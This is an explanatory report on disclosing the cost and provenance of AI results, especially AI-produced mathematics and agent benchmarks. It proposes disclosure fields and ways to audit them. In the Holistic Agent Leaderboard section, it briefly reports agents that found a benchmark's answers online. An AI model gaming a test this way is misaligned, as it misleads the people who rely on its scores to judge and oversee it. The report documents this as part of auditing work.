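Hajimiri and colleagues also tested whether memory helps enough to justify the tokens it uses. Agent Workflow Memory, another system they studied, records how an agent completed earlier tasks and reuses those steps. The table shows its results on the discussion site with the model Gemini 3 Flash, averaged over three runs of 106 tasks.

| System | Steps allowed | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
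|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 45.28% | 75,200 |
| Agent with workflow memory | 10 | 47.48% | 87,200 |
| Plain agent | 15 | 47.48% | 77,700 |

When both agents are limited to ten steps, the memory appears to add 2.2 percentage points to the score but uses 16% more tokens. With a limit of 15 steps, the plain agent matches the ten-step memory agent's score and still uses 11% fewer tokens. The extra steps add little to the plain agent's average token use, presumably because many tasks end before the tenth step.

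The gain was already small, at about two tasks, and scores varied by a point or two between runs. This was also the memory's best case with Gemini 3 Flash, since the plain agent scored higher on the other three sites even with ten steps.

With each of three models, a plain agent with 15 steps and shortened page text had the highest average score across all four sites. With one model, GPT-5.4-mini, it used slightly more tokens than two of the three systems it was compared with, so the budgets were only roughly equal. The tasks also rarely depended on earlier ones, and a memory could be worth the tokens it uses when they do.

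In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), a simple method did at least as well as a complex one on six of nine mathematical problems when both had the same budget. Each method had $20 per problem to improve a mathematical bound, such as how large a set of circles can fit in a square. The complex method, ShinkaEvolve, repeatedly selects and rewrites programs. The simple one asks a model for batches of programs and shows it some earlier ones that ran. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have affected the count. They couldn't make a fair comparison with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's closed system, because its budget is unknown.

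They also found that expert advice in the prompt can be mistaken for efficiency in the system. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published circle-packing result in three out of three runs when the prompt included hints about the problem, but in only one out of three without them. A comparison therefore needs equal prompts as well as equal budgets.

#### What counts as equal

Researchers who compare AI systems at equal cost have to choose which cost to equalize, and the choice can affect the result. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups of agents the same limit on reasoning tokens. The single agents usually did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts. But the limit excluded prompts and final answers, so it didn't count the tokens that agents in a group use to read each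 other's messages. Actual use also differed, because a single Gemini agent tended to stop well short of its limit.

The size of the token budget also affects the comparison. *PACE* (2026), a reanalysis of such studies, reports that debating agents were 7.7 points ahead of single agents at 100 reasoning tokens, 1.2 points behind at 500, and 2.3 to 3.5 points behind from 1,000 to 10,000. The lead at 100 tokens means little because the limit cut off the reasoning of both.

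A comparison that matches spending can still understate the total cost. *TurboEvolve* (2026), which presents another system for improving programs, compares methods that spend the same amount on model calls, but it doesn't count the computation used to test the programs. It also reports the best score from five runs, so someone trying to reproduce that score may have to pay for all five.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

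*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the earlier *AI Agents That Matter*, measured cost and accuracy together. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks using the same software, which logged every model call. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each.

On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper system did at least as well as the most expensive one. Princeton University's public *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website shows an extreme case on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. One system scored 9.2% for $1.74, and another got the same score for $111.11, about 64 times as much.

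The results also depend on whether one counts dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best tradeoffs between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but one of the best between accuracy and dollars on only one. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that dollars are the right measure for a customer choosing a product, but that a scientist comparing methods needs a measure that doesn't change when prices do.

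Kapoor and colleagues also used full logs to find problems other than cost. They found eight cases in which an agent had located a benchmark's answers online. They also found that the instructions for one customer-service agent contained examples from the test, and they discarded its results after paying for the runs.

Cost limits this kind of testing. The team didn't run Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on everything else. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. It also notes that a rival leaderboard, Terminal-Bench 2.0, lacks comparable detail on the cost of each run.

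The website now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability. The newest model among its top results is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so readers can't use the leaderboard to check claims about Astra or Fable.

A shared procedure also didn't remove the effect of the agent's harness. Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* records that in December 2025 the team declared one of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, solved. Opus 4.5 had scored 77.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code, or 95.5% after people corrected grading errors, which was far better than it had done with the team's original harness.

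### Larger audits and where they disagree

Audits of thousands of papers have mostly checked whether the papers report the hardware they used. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing. The share that named the type of GPU, the chip used for most AI work, rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025.

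Chen and colleagues checked 240 of the papers that reported GPUs and found that only 38% gave any sign of how much the GPUs were used, such as a running time, a number of runs or a token count. About half of all the papers named a GPU, so perhaps a fifth of the total included such information.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found much lower reporting rates. Only 16.5% of the papers they examined, from 2022 to 2024, stated the number of GPUs, while 38.5% of the papers Chen and colleagues examined gave both the number and the type. The two audits covered different years and conferences, but part of the gap arises because Hao and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to read the papers. In a check of 312 papers, human readers found the number of GPUs in 172 and the model found it in 116. If the model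 missed the same share across all the papers, the true rate would be about 24%.

The readers' and the model's results differed even more for GPU hours, which are closer to a measure of cost. The readers found them in 249 of the 312 papers, and the model in only about 32. An auditor could therefore conclude that most researchers report GPU hours or that almost none do, depending on which results they used.

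Hao and colleagues also asked researchers how many GPUs they had used. Of the 140 papers where the answer could be compared with the published number, 46% had used more GPUs than reported and 15% had used fewer. Some respondents explained that the extra GPUs could have gone to experiments that didn't make it into the paper. Academic papers, like company announcements, can therefore leave unsuccessful work out of the total. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), for example, answers "yes" to a conference's question about whether it documents its computing resources, but its totals exclude the preliminary experiments it acknowledges.

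Releasing code doesn't close this gap. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

The audits also differ on whether disclosure is improving. Chen and colleagues found steady improvement in papers, whereas Ding and colleagues cite a decline in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers. Developers were especially secretive about training data and computation.

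Company documents also often omit basic test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, developers gave 0% of these settings and outsiders gave 16.6%. The settings include the randomness of the model's answers and the maximum length of its output, but not cost.

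Reporting rates seem to vary more with where people publish than with who employs them. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU reporting between papers with and without industry authors in their sample of conference papers. Hao and colleagues found that conferences requiring details about computing resources tended to have higher reporting rates.

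## What a disclosure of cost and provenance should contain

A disclosure rule works only if people know what to disclose. In 2026, three groups of researchers proposed what to disclose when AI contributes to mathematics, each for a different audience.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) wrote *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* for AI companies. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but with OpenAI's agreement they formed an independent group instead. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers and Wood, who had both commented on the unit distance proof. The group says that a mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the group says the company should publish details of how its model produced it.

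The group wrote that a "clear plurality" of the people who answered its survey supported these recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong opinions are the most likely to answer, so the 600 replies don't show what most mathematicians want.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* is mainly for individual mathematicians. Its working group recommends that every paper include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section, but leaves the section's form open because it expects the form to evolve.

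*From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics that Tao co-wrote, contains a checklist for large projects. Researchers fill in each of its seven fields or mark it "not applicable", so a reader can tell an omission from a field that doesn't apply.

| What to disclose | AGMAI, for AI companies | Leiden Declaration, for authors | *From Solvers to Research*, for large projects |
|---|---|---|---|
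| Model and tools | Name of the model | Tools used | Models and tools, with their settings |
| Prompts | For each result | Not specified | Yes |
| Reasoning | A summary for each result, and ideally the first output | Not specified | Full records, where lawful and practical |
| Time and cost | Time taken and estimated cost of each result | Computing resources | Computation, search budgets and stopping rules |
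| Failures | Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Not specified | Everything attempted, including excluded runs, and the denominator |
| Choice of problems | How the company chose them, and how AI came to be used on each | Not specified | Who made the selection |
| Earlier work | A literature search, with citations even for ideas the model found independently | Active effort to credit sources, and a statement where that isn't possible | How the researchers searched for earlier work |

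AGMAI asks how AI came to be used on a problem, and the other two lists have no close equivalent. In the Navier–Stokes case, answering this would have required OpenAI to mention the rumor that prompted its search.

The group's wording on failures is weaker because the company decides which problems are "comparable". Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 problems. If the company considers 60 of the other 90 much harder, it could report only 30 failures, making the success rate appear to be 25% instead of 10%. The checklist avoids this by covering everything the researchers attempted.

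### Stating what a cost includes

None of the three lists defines what a cost estimate should include. OpenAI's August figure of $2,000 is an estimated cost, so a similar figure for each result would satisfy AGMAI's wording even if that figure left out every failed attempt.

Some research papers show how to be more precise about cost. *IdeaReward* (2026), which presents a benchmark for systems that judge research ideas, gives the token prices it used (8 yuan per million tokens read and 28 per million written) and the exchange rate. It also states that one of its estimates leaves out exceptional repair rounds. It is less helpful about models that ran on local chips, which it lists as having no added cost for model access. To compare them with the others, a reader has to estimate the cost of the chips.

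When a disclosure clearly states what its cost figure excludes, readers can adjust the figure themselves. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared database of AI test results, estimates that 230,000 evaluations would cost about $4,140 with a very cheap model. This excludes the cost of having another AI judge the answers. Each evaluation takes 120,000 tokens without the judge and apparently 192,000 with it. If the extra tokens cost the same on average as the rest, the full cost would be about $6,600.

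The best example of cost disclosure is in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a study of a system that writes notes for patients' records. It separates four costs: building the test cases, clinicians' time, generating the scoring criteria and running the models. Twenty evaluators logged their hours every week, and the researchers checked the model costs against usage and billing records. A company could report the cost of a theorem in the same way, with separate lines for the search, the Lean proof and people's time.

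Benchmark scores also need a record of who ran the test. Reuel and colleagues designed a reporting format called Evaluation Cards, based on 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Each card shows whether a result came from the model's developer, an outsider or both working together. A partly completed card is still valid, which makes the format easier to adopt, but a reader can't tell whether the developer overlooked a blank field, withheld the information or had nothing to report.

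### Testing the October release

OpenAI released its October papers one week after AGMAI published its recommendations, and wrote that it had drawn on those recommendations. The table compares the two.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" | No |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for 10 of 372 results | For 3% |
| Summarized reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same 10 | For 3% |
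| Time and estimated cost for each result | An average in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted, so about 3,600 with no result | Mostly |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results | Partly |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code | No |

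OpenAI reported how many problems it had attempted, which was a major improvement on August, when it did not. It also promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases, and to fund workshops where mathematicians can study the results.

The missing prompts are harder to explain. According to Dent, OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, many of the prompts may have been a standard text with a different problem inserted, and publishing them all would have taken little work. OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, but the prompts would already have been in its logs.

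Ten prompts could still have been good evidence if OpenAI had picked them at random. If people had heavily guided half of the 372 results, the chance that ten randomly chosen prompts would all come from the other half is about one in a thousand. If OpenAI picked the ten by hand, they may come from the runs with the least human guidance.

GitHub meets part of the request for a repository. It records changes, and OpenAI lists the proofs it has withdrawn or repaired. But OpenAI could still delete the repository or rewrite its history. The company has said it is looking for an alternative that the mathematical community would host.

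AGMAI can't require OpenAI to do the rest. A week before the recommendations came out, Hairer wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that companies could ignore the group's advice or present it to suit their public relations. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians who refuse to explain how companies should release results can hardly complain when companies do it badly. The group opposes testing advanced problems on unreleased models, though a reader could take OpenAI's mention of the group as a sign of approval.

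### Objections to disclosure

#### Trade secrets

A company could object that full records would help its competitors, who could train their own models on its model's reasoning. Its prompts or harness settings might also reveal methods that took a long time to develop.

This is a good argument against publishing raw reasoning, but AGMAI asks only for a summary. The argument is much weaker against publishing counts. The number of problems a model failed to solve may embarrass the company, but it reveals very little about how the model works. OpenAI also published the number of output tokens for Navier–Stokes, so it would be hard to argue that the same figure is too sensitive to publish for ten smaller results.

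#### The burden on authors

Reuel and colleagues warn that forms filled in by hand duplicate existing work and that few developers have adopted them. In their data, the typical benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the fields they looked for. If a disclosure took half an hour per result, OpenAI would have needed 186 hours to complete the disclosures for the October release, or nearly five working weeks for one person.

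Software can do most of the work of compiling a disclosure. It can copy the model version, running time and token counts from the logs, which leaves people to describe how they chose the problems and what guidance they gave. A mathematician who has used several chatbots on and off for a year has a harder task, because there is no single log and a subscription bill doesn't list tokens.

The amount of detail should therefore depend on the claim. A company that advertises that AI proved a theorem for $200 should document that cost. Kretschmer (2026) opens *On AI Disclosures* with a good short example of a disclosure for an essay. He names GPT-5.6 Sol, lists what he used it for, including searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that all the writing is human. He doesn't give a token count, and doesn't need to, because he makes no claim about cost.

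#### Weak enforcement

Kretschmer served on the program committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose their use of AI. He found the policy so vague that it was "effectively useless". Few of the authors who tried to follow it gave enough detail to help reviewers, and the conference rarely disciplined those who broke it.

Of the 42 papers he had to review, he judged at least 12 to be low-quality work that relied heavily on AI, and half of those were obvious. One of the less obvious ones received positive scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. In another case, the authors admitted they had never read their own submission. They were testing whether AI-written papers could get past referees and planned to train their system on the referees' comments.

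Kretschmer identified these papers by his own judgment and saw only one reviewer's share of the submissions, so his numbers don't show how common the problem was across the conference. But they suggest why the rule failed. An author can answer "describe your use of AI" with "we used ChatGPT", and a reviewer has no basis for calling the answer incomplete. If the form has a field for the number of attempts, a reviewer can see when it has been left blank.

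Specific fields in a disclosure won't stop people who are determined to deceive, such as the authors who hid that they hadn't read their paper. But the fields force such people to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than a vague one.

Honest authors may also suffer if reviewers think less of papers that disclose heavy AI use. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommend crediting people for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. They also suggest that large groups list who did the investigation, validation and writing. If that work counted toward hiring and promotion, authors would have less reason to hide that a model produced the first proof.

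#### Disclosed numbers can be wrong

A complete disclosure can still contain mistakes, such as the wrong prices in Adamczewski and Bloom's test of Astra. A record of the tokens used makes such mistakes easier to correct.

Outsiders rarely have the chance to find such errors. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in their data had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. Many of those differences probably came from different settings rather than mistakes, but readers can't tell which without knowing the settings.

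### Ways to check a disclosure

*From Solvers to Research* distinguishes three ways of reproducing a mathematical result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the formal proofs for 42% of the October results. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the check on the proof about the zeta function. Mathematicians can try to reconstruct the arguments independently by studying the papers. But only OpenAI can rerun the process, because it hasn't released the model.

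To check the cost, someone has to examine the company's records or run the model again.

#### Logs and auditors

A company can keep its logs private and still prove that it hasn't altered them since the run ended. When the run ends, the company publishes a hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from the log file. Any edit to the file changes the hash. If an auditor later calculates the hash again and gets the same code, nobody has changed the logs since the company published it.

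A hash of the logs doesn't prove that they were complete. A company could also publish a hash of its problem list before starting, so that others can check how many problems it attempted. It then couldn't remove failures from that list undetected, but it could register several lists and reveal only the one with the best results, so an auditor would need to see all of them.

An auditor should start with the company's internal usage records and check that each run appears in the disclosure, because starting with the disclosure would never reveal a run the company had left out. If the company omitted 10% of its runs and the auditor picks 30 at random from the records, the chance of finding at least one omitted run is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 1% are missing, the auditor needs about 300 runs for the same confidence. Either sample is manageable, and the company's methods can stay confidential.

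The auditor's independence matters too, so auditors should disclose who funds them, as Epoch AI does for FrontierMath. Epoch AI also lets readers browse the logs of its runs on the benchmark's public problems, so they can see exactly how it tests a model while most of the 338 problems remain private. A company could similarly publish complete logs for a random sample of problems, including failures.

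#### Reruns after release

OpenAI has said it is working to release the model behind the October results. If it does, outsiders could pick 50 of the roughly 4,000 problems at random and give the model one attempt at each. At Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, this would cost $5,000 to $50,000 if failures cost as much as successes. If the model solved five of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 3% to 22%. That would be consistent with OpenAI's reported rate of 9.3%, but also with 5% or 15%.

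OpenAI would have to provide the full problem list for such a test. The testers would also have to block internet access, because the solutions are now public, and make sure the model hadn't seen them in training. The released model might differ from the one OpenAI used, as happened with o3. And a rerun can't show how much people guided the model the first time.

#### Permanent records

A company can change an announcement on its website after people have cited it. Someone who reads OpenAI's August announcement today can't see the original sentence that mathematicians objected to.

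AGMAI wants every result to be deposited in a scholarly repository that gives each document a permanent identifier and records later changes. The Leiden Declaration has such an identifier. The disclosure should be in the same repository as the proof, so that a correction to the cost is as visible as a correction to the mathematics.

### A disclosure for the August claim

The table is a disclosure for OpenAI's $2,000 figure, completed as far as public information allows. "Unknown" means that OpenAI's announcement doesn't provide the information.

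| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | Roughly $2,000 |
| Source and date | OpenAI, August 1, 2026 |
| Results covered | All ten, on the most natural reading |
| Model | An internal version of Astra (exact version unknown) |
| Harness and tools | Unknown |
| Prompts | Unknown |
| Guidance from people during the search | Unknown |
| Tokens (new input, cached input and output) | Unknown |
| Prices | Sol's list prices, then $5, $0.50 and $30 per million tokens |
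| Running time | Unknown |
| Failed attempts on the ten problems | Unknown, as is whether the figure includes them |
| Other problems attempted | Some (number unknown) |
| How OpenAI selected the ten results | Unknown |
| Costs left out | Preparing the manuscripts and formalizing the proofs (amounts unknown) |
| Record of the reasoning | The model's own narration for each solution, but not the original reasoning |
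| Outside check of the figure | None mentioned |

Seven of the 16 fields are completely unknown and three more are partly unknown. OpenAI could fill in nearly all of them from its logs.

The date matters because Sol's prices soon changed. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI cut them on August 21 to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, as a promotion lasting at least three months. A reader who used September's prices to work out how many tokens $2,000 bought on August 1 would overestimate the number by 25% if the tokens were all new input and by 50% if they were all output.

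The entry for other problems attempted may need more than one number. 新智元's *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports Brown's remark that OpenAI had not yet solved a Millennium Prize Problem. If OpenAI had tried one, it could reasonably leave that attempt out of a count of "comparable" failures. But one long attempt could have cost more than all ten solutions, so the disclosure should list it separately.

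OpenAI could have given the missing information in two sentences like these, in which the numbers are invented: "Our model solved 10 of the 110 problems we gave it, with one attempt at each. The ten successful attempts used $2,000 worth of tokens at Sol's prices on August 1, 2026, and all 110 used $22,000 worth."

### What to do with an unsourced figure

A reader or journalist who comes across a figure without a source can take these steps:

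1. Trace the figure back to whoever first published it. If a page names no source, search for the number together with another detail from the same page, such as the running time.
2. Copy the original wording and date, including words like "roughly", "up to" or "would cost".
3. Work out what the number covers. It may be a total or an average per problem, a list price or actual spending, and the cost of finding a solution or of producing a finished paper.
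4. Ask the company how many problems it tried, how many attempts it made and whether the figure includes the failures. If it doesn't answer, report that.
5. If there is a token count, multiply it by the model's price on that date. The result may be off by a factor of two because of cached tokens, but a factor of ten needs an explanation.
6. If the origin doesn't turn up, leave the number out or state that nobody has traced it.

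Step 4 is the one to keep when time is short, because failures can change the figure most. For the August figure, a journalist could have written: "OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an older model's prices. It has not said how many other problems it tried."
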